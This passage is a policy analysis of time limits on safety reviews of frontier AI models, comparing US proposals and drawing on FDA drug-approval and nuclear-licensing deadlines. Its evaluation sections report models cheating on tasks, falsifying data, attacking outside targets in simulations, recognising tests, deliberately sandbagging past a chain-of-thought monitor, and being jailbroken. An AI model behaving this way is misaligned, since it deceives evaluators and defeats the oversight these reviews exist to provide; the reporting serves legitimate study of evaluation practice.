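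When the wait ends, the developer may use the model even if nobody has examined it, unless a qualified agency extends the period. Freedom Bunker specifies no limit on the length or number of extensions, so the agency could turn the wait into an indefinite ban on using the model for capabilities research. The agency would also need some evidence to justify an extension, so the power to extend would probably lead to a government review during the wait.

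Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that the regulator is the plan's single point of failure, because Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could stop it. He also argues that rules for companies with large legal departments let those companies write the rules and keep others out. A firm limit on extensions would answer part of the first complaint. The second is harder to judge. The law would apply only to labs at or near the frontier, so at first it would slow the leaders and help those behind them catch up. A newcomer would face the same delay once it reached the frontier, with less money to cover months of waiting.

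Foreign competitors would gain more directly, since an American law would not bind them. Amodei called a delay of six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A wait of 60 to 90 days is longer, and if it delayed the next generation of models by as much, it would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead. Amodei pairs the plan with export controls on China and safety talks with its government, so the effect on the US lead depends partly on whether those succeed.

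The exemption for safety work is hard to define because the same work can also speed up AI development. For example, if Anthropic asks a new model to find security flaws in its training software, the fixes protect the company from theft, but they may also make training more reliable and so speed up the next model. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from a software developer's newsletter called Tech Trenches, objects that Anthropic decides for itself what the exemption covers. It says the essay doesn't mention anyone checking the 14 days or a public log of the jobs that used the new model. METR has been assessing Anthropic's models and safety practices under an agreement from October, so an outside body could do the checking if Anthropic asked it to.

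The newsletter is equally sceptical of a separate delay. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January for its next model, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Outsiders never saw the original date and cannot confirm when training begins. Tech Trenches accepts that the company did delay something, because it disclosed a delay in a securities filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic says the extra time let it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems. The Straits Times doesn't report how serious those issues were.

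Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. But Tech Trenches points out that the legal speed limit has no bill text, sponsor or committee so far. A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress in October was milder in one respect, because it would have let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model only over an imminent risk of harm as large as the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophe requires. The audits of AI-built AI in Trahan's revised bill would inform officials about the process Amodei wants to slow, but published accounts of the bill mention no waiting period.

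### How the limits compare

None of these plans exempts the most dangerous models from a review deadline. The clearest exemption, for safety work during a waiting period, lets a developer act sooner. The NSA bill's extra 30 days come closest to giving reviewers more time for a hard case.

| Instrument | Kind of limit | Length | When the time runs out | Extensions and exemptions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
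| Executive Order 14409 | Limit on government access before partner release | Up to 30 days | Developer may release; no verdict required | No terms for an extension | In force, voluntary |
| OpenAI blueprint | Review cap | Number of days left to Congress | Developer may release | None proposed | Company proposal |
| American AI Security Act | Review cap | 30 days | Developer may release | Possible 30-day extension | House bill, in committee |
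| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Order expiry | At most 45 days | Restriction lapses unless a final order replaces it | New provisional order only on materially different facts | House bill, under revision |
| FRONTIER Act, final order | Order expiry | 90 days | Restriction lapses | Renewable for up to 90 days at a time on a new finding | House bill, under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown order | No expiry reported | No lapse reported | Incidents in structured testing fall outside the bill | House bill, in committee |
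| Amodei's speed limit | Waiting period | 60 to 90 days | Developer may use the model to build successors | Agency may extend; safety work exempt | Proposal without a bill |
| Anthropic's own rule | Waiting period | 14 days | Anthropic may use the model to build successors | Safety, security and alignment work exempt | Voluntary company policy |

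## How much safety testing fits into a fixed number of days?

In a few days, outside evaluators can run thousands of short automated tests on a new model and try the attacks they already know. They usually can't design a test for an ability nobody expected in that time, or check whether the developer's fixes work. Whether a 30-day window is long enough depends on how rare a failure the review has to rule out, and on how much of the work would go faster with more computers or people.

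### What takes the time

Evaluators first need access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got the final model, a version without safeguards, a setup guide and the raw chain of thought, which is the text a model produces while it reasons. Access can also be incomplete. When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing from long simulated attacks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Only the developer can fix such a fault, so preparing in advance helps more than adding evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes federally funded research centres as additional assessors for the US scheme. It acknowledges that another assessor adds time, but considers the delay manageable because the centres already have government contracts, secure facilities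 and technical staff.

Next, evaluators build or adapt their tests. Old tests become too easy. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. OpenAI therefore built a new version from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Harder tests also take longer to write and check. In its June progress report, METR (2026) noted that current agents can recreate complex programs that would take a person weeks. Several teams can write different tests at once, and they can start before the model arrives, but they can't prepare for a surprise in the same way. The evaluators who saw the hypothetical model Heron attack a simulated power grid on day 20 could only have started building the follow-up test that day.

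Evaluators then try to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. They vary the instructions, add tools or train the model further, so that a low score means the model can't do a task rather than that it refused. Astra scored 63% on a set of questions about practical obstacles to making biological weapons, below the expert baseline of 80%, but its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal or incomplete answer as correct to get an upper limit. Elicitation is partly trial and error, and each attempt builds on the last, so doubling the staff doesn't halve the time.

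More computing shortens the running of trials more than any other step. One part of OpenAI's automated search for ways around Astra's safeguards used about 200,000 hours of chip time, which would take just over eight days on a thousand chips and 20 hours on ten thousand. More machines allow more attempts to run at once, but they don't shorten each attempt. When OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser without human guidance, it took 29 hours, with up to 64 copies of the model working together. Experts then found that the test version lacked some of the browser's normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Laboratory studies of whether a model helps people do biological work are even harder to speed up, because more computing doesn't make cells grow faster.

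People also have to read transcripts of what the model did, because a score can be too high or too low. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, early versions of the model used the name of a software variable to work out how many answers were correct. METR had a worse problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR measures a model's time horizon, meaning how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those runs and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust, so it relied instead on OpenAI's other test scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Another AI model can flag suspicious transcripts, but people still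 have to decide what counts as cheating.

The last step is to fix faults and test again. AISI's experts needed six hours to find a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards that works across many requests, known as a universal jailbreak. OpenAI changed the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration problem, according to the technology site The Decoder. OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that this left the public relying on the company's word.

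### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* in each trial, and evaluators run *n* independent trials without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at the 95% level, set this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, evaluators can be 95% confident that the model fails less than once in 1,000 tries.

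| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Days at 500 trials a day | Days at 10,000 trials a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60 | 3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 600 | 30 |

The acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure does and how often people use the model. If users give it ten million tasks a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means 10,000 failures a day. That may be tolerable if a failure is a badly formatted table, but not if it is a deleted customer database. A rate of 1 in 100,000 would still mean 100 deleted databases a day.

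Higher-stakes systems need more testing time or more daily testing capacity, and capacity usually matters more. At 500 trials a day, a 30-day review can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 5,000. Extending the review to 90 days improves that only to 1 in 15,000, while raising capacity to 10,000 trials a day improves it to 1 in 100,000 within the original 30 days. Exempting a dangerous model from the time limit gives evaluators more days but doesn't increase the number of trials they can run each day.

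Ten thousand trials a day is realistic for short tasks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research job and checked whether it falsified data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs and in none of 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. By the rule of three, the failure rate with those instructions is below about 1 in 6,700. Apollo had three days for all its tests of Astra, so it ran about 10,000 trials of this one a day. For comparison, Apollo ran the test only 100 times on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was enough because that model falsified data in 36 of the runs. At Astra's rate, 100 runs would have turned up no falsified data about 84% of the time.

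The rule also assumes that evaluators see no failures. If they see one, they need about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000 to support the same limit of 1 in 1,000. If the developer repairs the fault, evaluators must start the count again, because the earlier trials tested a different model.

Suppose Heron's evaluators have 30 days and can run 500 trials a day. They spend two days getting access, 12 on building tests and elicitation, six running 3,000 trials and three reading transcripts. On day 23 they report a fault, which the developer repairs in four days. A second round of trials and reading would take nine days and end on day 36. With twice the computing power, each round of trials would take three days instead of six, and the review would end on day 30, with no time left to repair and retest a second fault.

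The rule is almost useless for long tasks. Three thousand attempts at 29 hours each would take about ten years one after another, or a vast number of machines running in parallel, so evaluators run only a handful. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that an early version of Mythos completed AISI's 32-step simulated network attack in three of ten attempts. The true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, but a single success is enough to show that the model can do it. If it had failed all ten times, its true success rate could still have been as high as 26%. It is therefore much easier to show in a short review that a model is dangerous than to show that one is safe.

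### When the calculation misleads

The trials have to be independent, and repeated runs of the same scenario often aren't. If 300,000 trials consist of 30 scenarios run 10,000 times each, and failures depend mainly on the scenario, the evaluators have in effect 30 trials. They can then rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 10 for new situations. In AISI's tests of Astra, a change of wording cut the failure rate thirtyfold. The institute gave the model a difficult hacking exercise in a simulation and watched for attacks on outside targets. Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. With more computing power, evaluators can run each scenario more times, but people still have to think of the scenarios.

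Trials also have to resemble real use. In its evaluation of the early version of Mythos, AISI noted that its simulated networks didn't penalize the model for setting off security alarms, so it couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. AISI plans to build networks with active monitoring and real-time response, which takes weeks or months of engineering, not just more runs of the old test. The lack of realism may exaggerate the danger in this test and may hide it in others.

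The assumption fails badly when someone is deliberately looking for the fault, because an attacker doesn't sample requests at random and can reuse the one method that works. AISI's jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. Without the jailbreak, thousands of such requests might all have been blocked, and the rule of three would have given a reassuringly low upper bound on the failure rate.

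Testers of safeguards therefore often report hours of effort instead of a failure rate. At the launch of Fable 5, The Decoder reported that, according to Anthropic, outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours on the model without finding a universal jailbreak. More staff can shorten that kind of work, since 25 people could put in 1,000 hours in one 40-hour week. But within days of the launch, Amazon researchers found the bypass that led to the June export controls. Their method was narrower than a universal jailbreak, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result, but it does show that a model can pass testing for one class of attack and still be vulnerable to others.

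The hardest assumption to check is that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting, and in 51% at the highest setting. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. More runs would not have solved the problem of test awareness, because if a model behaves well when it recognizes a test, even two million clean trials would be evidence only of how it behaves in tests.

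A fall in such remarks may not be a good sign either. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol made far fewer mentions of being tested than GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The model may have recognized fewer tests, or recognized them without mentioning it.

A model could also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do this on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read Astra's chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly. The experiment is not evidence that Astra sandbags without being told to, but it means evaluators can't rely on such a monitor to check whether a low score is deliberate.

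METR worries that further training could teach models to evade a company's monitoring instead of behaving better. It argues that ordinary pre-release testing can't settle this because the answer requires deep access to the company's internal systems. More time would not settle it for an evaluator with only the usual access.

### How long evaluators have had

The safety chapter of the European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign to give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt, debug, run and analyse their tests (European Commission, 2025). It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. The same standard applies to independent outside evaluators, whom companies must normally use unless the new model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed. CSET,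 a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act.

A 30-day window contains 20 to 22 weekdays, so it just meets the European figure of 20 business days if evaluators can start on the first morning. The Code's list of tasks leaves out arranging access and retesting after repairs, which would have to fit into the remaining time, at most two weekdays.

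*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats the 20 days as a requirement, which is stronger than the Code's wording, and finds that evaluators often get much less time. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that in three weeks or less, evaluators can find obvious weaknesses using existing tools but usually lack time to design new methods or rerun failed tests.

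| Model | Outside evaluator | Reported time | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo and AISI | Less than a week | Whether low rates of deception reflected awareness of testing |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | Six hours to find the jailbreak; total not stated | Whether the final safeguards worked |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Not stated | A reliable measure of its ability on long tasks |
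| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo | Three days, two of them with visible chain of thought | Whether low rates of misbehaviour meant anything |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI | "Limited"; no number given | How well monitors would catch it when it works as an agent |

More days would have helped in only some of these cases. AISI attributed the limited depth of its monitoring analysis of Astra to a lack of time. For GPT-5.5, AISI needed a correctly configured model. METR had trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. Redesigning the tasks might have reduced the cheating, but METR would first have had to read enough transcripts to understand the problem. CAISI is missing from the table because the US government doesn't publish how long each of its evaluations takes.

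Longer access has drawbacks too. Charnock and colleagues point out that the developer has to supervise it, that it may delay the release, and that the model may change so much over 20 business days that the evaluators end up testing a different version from the one released. They suggest that deeper access could partly make up for having less time. For example, if evaluators can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, they need fewer samples for a precise estimate. But they also need time to use the extra information.

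Evaluators can also gain time by separating part of the review from the launch. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with a four-week assessment window from 16 February to 16 March. The report assessed the risk from AI agents inside the companies, so the work didn't have to wait for a product to be ready. AISI has also had early access to Anthropic's systems. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, by September 2025 British researchers had received systems at several stages of development, along with early versions of the safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response to their findings. Evaluators who begin that early can write their tests and report the first faults before any 30-day review period starts. They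 still need the last days to test the finished model, since a late change can undo a fix or introduce a new fault.

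## Do deadlines make reviews faster, and do they lead to worse decisions?

No AI review scheme has run long enough to show how deadlines affect reviewers' decisions, but drug approval has. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had fixed time goals for its reviews since 1992, and researchers can compare the timing of each approval with what later happened to the drug. Approvals got faster, partly because the FDA hired more reviewers in the same years. Researchers still disagree about whether the deadlines also led the FDA to approve drugs with more safety problems.

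### Fees in exchange for deadlines

By the early 1990s the FDA had a large backlog of drug applications, and Congress worried about patients waiting for the drugs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*. The Act, passed in 1992, let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications. The fee for a full application with clinical data rose from $100,000 in 1993 to $573,500 in 2004. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2004) reports that yearly fee income grew from $28.5 million in 1993 to $149.1 million in 2002, when fees covered 47% of the cost of processing drug applications.

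In return, the FDA took on the goal of acting on 90% of priority applications within six months and 90% of standard ones within 12 months, later cut to ten. A priority drug is one that has no satisfactory alternative or improves significantly on existing treatments. These drugs got the shorter limit because their patients had the most to lose from a delay. The FDA could be late on one application in ten and still meet its goal, and nobody had to define in advance which applications deserved more time.

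KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes that no law required the FDA to meet the review deadlines. But the agency risked losing tens of millions of dollars for staff if it missed its goals, according to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), the main study of the deadlines' effects.

The FDA could meet its goal for reviewing a drug by approving it, rejecting it or sending the company a list of deficiencies to fix, which Berndt and colleagues compare to an academic journal's request to revise and resubmit. The FDA generally met its goals under the 1992 Act, but of the drugs it eventually approved, only 14% of the standard ones had approval by month 12, and only 22% of the priority ones by month six. AI evaluators could likewise meet a review cap by telling the developer on day 30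 to change the model and resubmit it.

| Period | Review goals (priority / standard) | Mean time to approval | Median time to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–86 | None | 33.6 months | 27.1 months |
| 1987–92 | None | 28.2 months | 23.8 months |
| 1992–97 | 6 / 12 months | 18.6 months | 15.2 months |
| 1997–2002 | 6 / 10 months | 16.1 months | 12.3 months |

Approval times were already falling by about 1.7% a year before the Act. Berndt and colleagues analysed 662 approvals from 1979 to 2004 to separate the Act's effect from that trend, controlling for factors such as the type of disease and the drug's priority status. They estimate that approval time would have fallen from 24.2 months in 1991 to 20.4 months in 2002 if the old trend had continued, but it fell to 14.2 months. The Act therefore accounts for about six of the ten months saved, and most of the gain came in its first five years.

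### Was it the deadline or the staff?

That estimate covers the whole Act, both the deadlines and the money. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) found that, across 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000, review times were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional FDA staff. The amount of money available for staff appeared to matter much more than where it came from. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, also attributes the faster approvals to the reviewers the FDA hired with the fees.

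But the staffing estimate can't hold over the whole period. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. At 3.3 months per 100 employees, that growth would have cut review times by almost 45 months, which is longer than the average approval took in the early 1980s. Either each additional employee saves less time than the one before, or the estimate also reflects other changes from the same years, possibly including the deadlines.

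Carpenter and colleagues isolated the deadline's effect by looking at the month in which each approval came. More reviewers should shorten reviews of every length, but only a deadline gives the FDA a reason to approve a drug in month 12 rather than month 14. The study covers 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, it estimates the chance that the FDA would approve a drug still under review, controlling for staff numbers.

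Under the six-month deadline, priority drugs were about 17 times as likely to be approved in their sixth month as in the same month before the deadline existed. They were about twice as likely to be approved in month four and about one and a half times as likely in month eight. However, large increases were not limited to the deadline month, since the ratio was also about 11 in month seven and 10 in month nine. The paper prints separate ratios for the two periods, but for priority drugs each is the reciprocal of the other, so they give only one before-and-after comparison.

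For standard drugs, the peak moved with the deadline. Under the 12-month goal, the ratio was about 12 in month 12 and only 0.4 in month 10. Under the 10-month goal, it was about 8 in month 10 and 4 in month 12. Staff numbers can't easily explain this shift.

The time saved by the deadline itself is harder to estimate. The deadline probably brought some approvals forward, but it may have delayed others. Under the ten-month goal, the estimates for months eight and nine are zero, which implies that no standard drug in the sample won approval in either month. Reviewers may have treated the deadline as a target and used all the time they had. If AI evaluators did the same, a 30-day maximum could become the normal length of a review, even for a small update that needs only a week.

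### Are last-minute approvals less safe?

If the FDA hurries to approve drugs before a deadline, it may approve some that it would otherwise have examined for longer. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported evidence of this in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008, finding that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The article led to a dispute with FDA officials, and the 2012 study re-examined the question with data from a longer period.

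The safety part of the 2012 study covers 337 new drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. It compares drugs approved in the deadline month or the month before with drugs approved at any other time. The analysis adjusts for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of existing drugs for the same disease, the company's past approvals and the year of submission. The ranges below are calculated from the study's standard errors.

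| Later event | Drugs approved just before the deadline, compared with others | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| New black-box warning, a prominent safety warning on the label | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Safety alerts (247 drugs) | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Discontinuation of a dosage form | 1.5 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

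The ranges are very wide. If companies or the FDA withdrew 2% of drugs approved at other times, the central estimate would put the withdrawal rate for last-minute approvals at about 12%, but anything from 3% to 39% would fit the data. The result in the last row could easily be due to chance.

Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the cause is the agency's incentives near the end of a review. Everyone can see a missed deadline immediately, while the harm from a hasty approval is uncertain and may take years to appear. The FDA also settles a drug's label in the last weeks, and the label tells doctors who should not take the drug and what to watch for. Government inspectors reported in 2003 that FDA staff felt pressed to "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process".

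The FDA also consulted its outside advisory committees less often once it had deadlines. For drugs approved just before the deadline, the drop was statistically significant in only one of two models, so the evidence for this explanation is weak. If it is right, some of the harm came from poor warnings rather than from approving drugs the FDA should have rejected. AI evaluators do similar work at the end of a review, when they retest the developer's fixes and may recommend limits on who can use the model.

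Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, reject the 2012 study's safety finding. They argue that the study left out obvious confounding variables (other factors that could explain the link) and that its data contained several clear errors. After correcting the data and adding plausible variables, they found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli had taken the FDA's side in the 2008 dispute, so he had an interest in defending the agency's record. The objection is still plausible, because the ranges are so wide that reclassifying a few drugs could remove the result.

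Selection is the main difficulty. A drug with an unresolved safety question takes longer to review, so it is more likely to still be under review when the deadline approaches. The same drug may be more likely to need a warning later, even if another month of review would have changed nothing. Carpenter and colleagues tried to correct for this by comparing last-minute approvals with drugs that had taken about as long to approve before the Act, and found a similar pattern. But the average approval before the Act took more than two years. A drug approved in 11 or 12 months back then was unusually quick and probably easy to review, so it isn't a fair match for a drug approved in the same month under the deadline.

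The evidence that approvals bunch up near deadlines is much stronger than the evidence that this causes harm. Schick and colleagues dispute the link with later safety problems but not the monthly pattern of approvals. The wide ranges of the estimates are consistent with a serious effect on safety or hardly any. In their own checks, Carpenter and colleagues found no significant evidence that approval close to the deadline made drugs safer.

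If deadlines did reduce safety, that loss would still have to be weighed against the benefits of faster approval. Chorniy and Bailey studied drugs approved between 1999 and 2005. In disease categories where the FDA took three months longer on average, companies had one fewer drug in development. The delays may have discouraged research, or diseases that are hard to study may have both slower reviews and fewer drugs. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm overall, but point out that any harm from rushed approvals would fall on patients, the people the deadlines were supposed to help.

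### What happens at other agencies

The FDA had unusually favourable conditions for meeting a deadline, because companies paid for more reviewers and the agency could answer on time without finishing the case. Even so, GAO found that the Act contributed to heavier workloads, higher turnover and less training among reviewers.

Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, look at US federal agencies more broadly. They treat control over timing as a form of power over an agency, separate from control over its budget, appointments and procedures. They find that deadlines affected how long agencies took to act, and they also examine whether agencies under deadlines switched to alternative procedures or allowed less public participation. If an agency saves time by leaving out a step, it hasn't done the same work more efficiently. The FDA's less frequent use of advisory committees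 may be an example.

Congress often sets far more deadlines than an agency can easily meet. One 1984 hazardous-waste law contained at least 44 for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Mastrodimos (2023, *Stanford Law Review*) calls agency delay a chronic problem and reports that federal agencies have missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines. This number shows that a legal deadline often isn't enough to make an agency act on time, but it doesn't show how late the agencies were or how long they would have taken without a deadline.

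Pesticide regulation changed in much the same way as drug approval. In 1988 Congress gave the EPA ten years to re-register 700 substances. Later amendments added more deadlines but also let the agency collect fees. Most of the American plans for AI review set the deadline first, although OpenAI's would wait until CAISI has enough capacity.

### Drug reviews in one to two months

In June 2025 the FDA began testing a much shorter timetable than the 1992 Act's. Under the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme, it promised to review selected drugs in one to two months instead of the standard 10 to 12, according to *US FDA pondering next steps for CNPV* (Serebrov, 2026). To qualify, a drug had to serve one of five national priorities, such as meeting a public health crisis, lowering prices or bringing manufacturing to the United States.

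*FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) describes several changes that made the shorter timetable possible: more frequent contact between the FDA and the company, review by a council from several disciplines, and rolling review, in which the company submits parts of its application as it finishes them. Rolling review lets the FDA start work before the application is complete, so part of the time saved comes from doing work earlier, as with the early previews of GPT-5.6.

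The FDA approved its first voucher drug on 9 December 2025. By March it had approved four, all within two months, and rejected one, according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* (2026). At least three of the four approvals involved familiar medicines. One was Augmentin XR, an extended-release antibiotic that the FDA first approved in 2002, and another was a higher dose of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The third was a combination of two cancer drugs that had cut the risk of death by 54% in a late-stage trial, and a result that strong makes a decision easier.

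These cases show that the FDA can decide quickly when it chooses the applications and gives them special attention. They don't show that it could review every new drug in two months, or what would happen to the other applications if it tried. By June, the 22 vouchers had led to seven approvals, and the later ones included a gene therapy for hearing loss. It is much too early to judge safety. Even if none of the seven drugs is ever withdrawn, the true withdrawal rate for drugs like them could be as high as 35%.

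Much of the criticism concerned who made the decisions. Representative Jake Auchincloss complained that the FDA's political leaders were almost wholly in charge of the approvals. Career reviewers would normally have more control. Sanofi reportedly asked the FDA to revoke its voucher for the diabetes drug Tzield after Tracy Beth Høeg, then acting head of the drug centre, interfered in the review. Her replacement confirmed the interference in a memo, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s new voucher program hints at broader policy agenda, making many ‘uncomfortable’*. A reviewer with only weeks to finish has less time to resist political interference or document disagreements, though a very short deadline need not involve such interference.

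Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, wanted to end the programme because the FDA already had other fast routes. Drug companies liked the speed, but at a public hearing on 4 June they asked for clearer rules on how the agency picks and reviews drugs.

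The programme depended heavily on Marty Makary, the commissioner who created it. He left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported in November that the agency had quietly shelved the programme. McGovern notes that the health department says the pilot continues. By contrast, the 1992 Act, which Congress has repeatedly renewed, has outlasted many commissioners.

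### The 18-month limit on reactor licensing

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, is trying to meet new deadlines while losing experienced staff. On 23 May 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to set deadlines of 18 months for decisions on building and operating new reactors and 12 months for those on keeping existing ones running. He blamed slow regulation for the decline in construction. The government had authorized 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, but only two new ones had entered commercial operation since.

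Power Magazine's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) describes the results the NRC reported a year later. The agency had issued the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades, to TerraPower in Wyoming, and had renewed 18 operating licences. It had also finished a renewal for the Robinson plant in less than 12 months, its fastest review of that kind. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, called the order "the catalyst".

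The Robinson renewal shows that the NRC can meet the 12-month limit, at least for a plant with a long operating record. An untested reactor design is harder to review. Besides the order, the agency faced pressure from Congress, which had passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 to speed up the deployment of advanced reactors. These results can't yet show whether faster licensing affects safety, because serious reactor accidents are rare and design weaknesses may stay hidden for years.

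Public hearings also caused delays. When someone contested a licence, the NRC used to wait for its staff to finish the technical review before starting the hearing, which often took years. Under a rule published on 3 November 2026, the hearing starts as soon as practicable after the NRC admits a dispute, and runs alongside the technical review. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reports limits of 18 months for the most complex cases, 12 for simpler ones and six for the simplest.

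Those limits are longer tiers rather than exemptions, because even the review of an entirely new reactor has a deadline. The NRC generally assigns applications to tiers by features it can see at the start. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that an application for a new reactor usually goes on the 18-month track, while one that uses an approved design can go on the 12-month track. AI evaluators often can't assign a model to a tier that early.

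The NRC also expects to save time by using existing evidence. A rule from October lets companies reuse test data from reactor projects run by the energy and defence departments. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, worried that the rule could weaken independent oversight, partly because some of the data could be classified. The NRC responded that it would still make its own safety judgement and hold applicants to the same requirements. How much independent checking it can do depends on its staff.

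The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 full-time jobs at the NRC in the 2027 budget, on top of earlier losses. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most experienced people and that interns and fellows would replace them, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Senators asked whether reviewers might skip steps. At the FDA, a cut of 200 people would be associated with reviews about six and a half months longer, according to the 2003 staffing estimate. That figure doesn't apply to the NRC because nuclear licensing is different work, but the NRC will have to save time in other ways to meet the limits with fewer people.

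The NRC has had mixed success with deadlines for its own rules. In March it finished a new licensing framework for advanced reactors about 21 months before Congress's deadline. But the executive order also gave it 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to rewrite its regulations as a whole. The largest part of that work is a 553-page proposal issued in July. At the time, Nieh expected the final version to reach the commissioners around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

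The new hearing limits apply only to proceedings that the NRC announces on or after 3 December 2026. If one of the first complex cases uses its full 18 months, it will end in mid-2028.

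## What should happen when the time runs out?

The FDA and the NRC work under a default hold, so if they miss a deadline, the applicant must wait until they decide. The two American plans to cap AI review times, OpenAI's blueprint and the American AI Security Act, would instead use default release, which lets the developer go ahead once the time runs out. Legislators could also require the reviewer to justify any further delay, in court or in writing. In 2016 Congress replaced default release with a default hold in US chemicals law but kept the 90-day deadline, so results before and after the change can be compared.

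### Who has to act

Under default release, the developer can release the model if the reviewer hasn't objected by the deadline. This gives reviewers a strong reason to sort cases early and spend most of their time on the worrying ones, but also a reason to object on thin evidence shortly before the deadline. Developers benefit when reviewers have less time, so they may answer questions slowly or file during a busy month. Stopping the clock while the reviewer waits for late answers removes part of that advantage.

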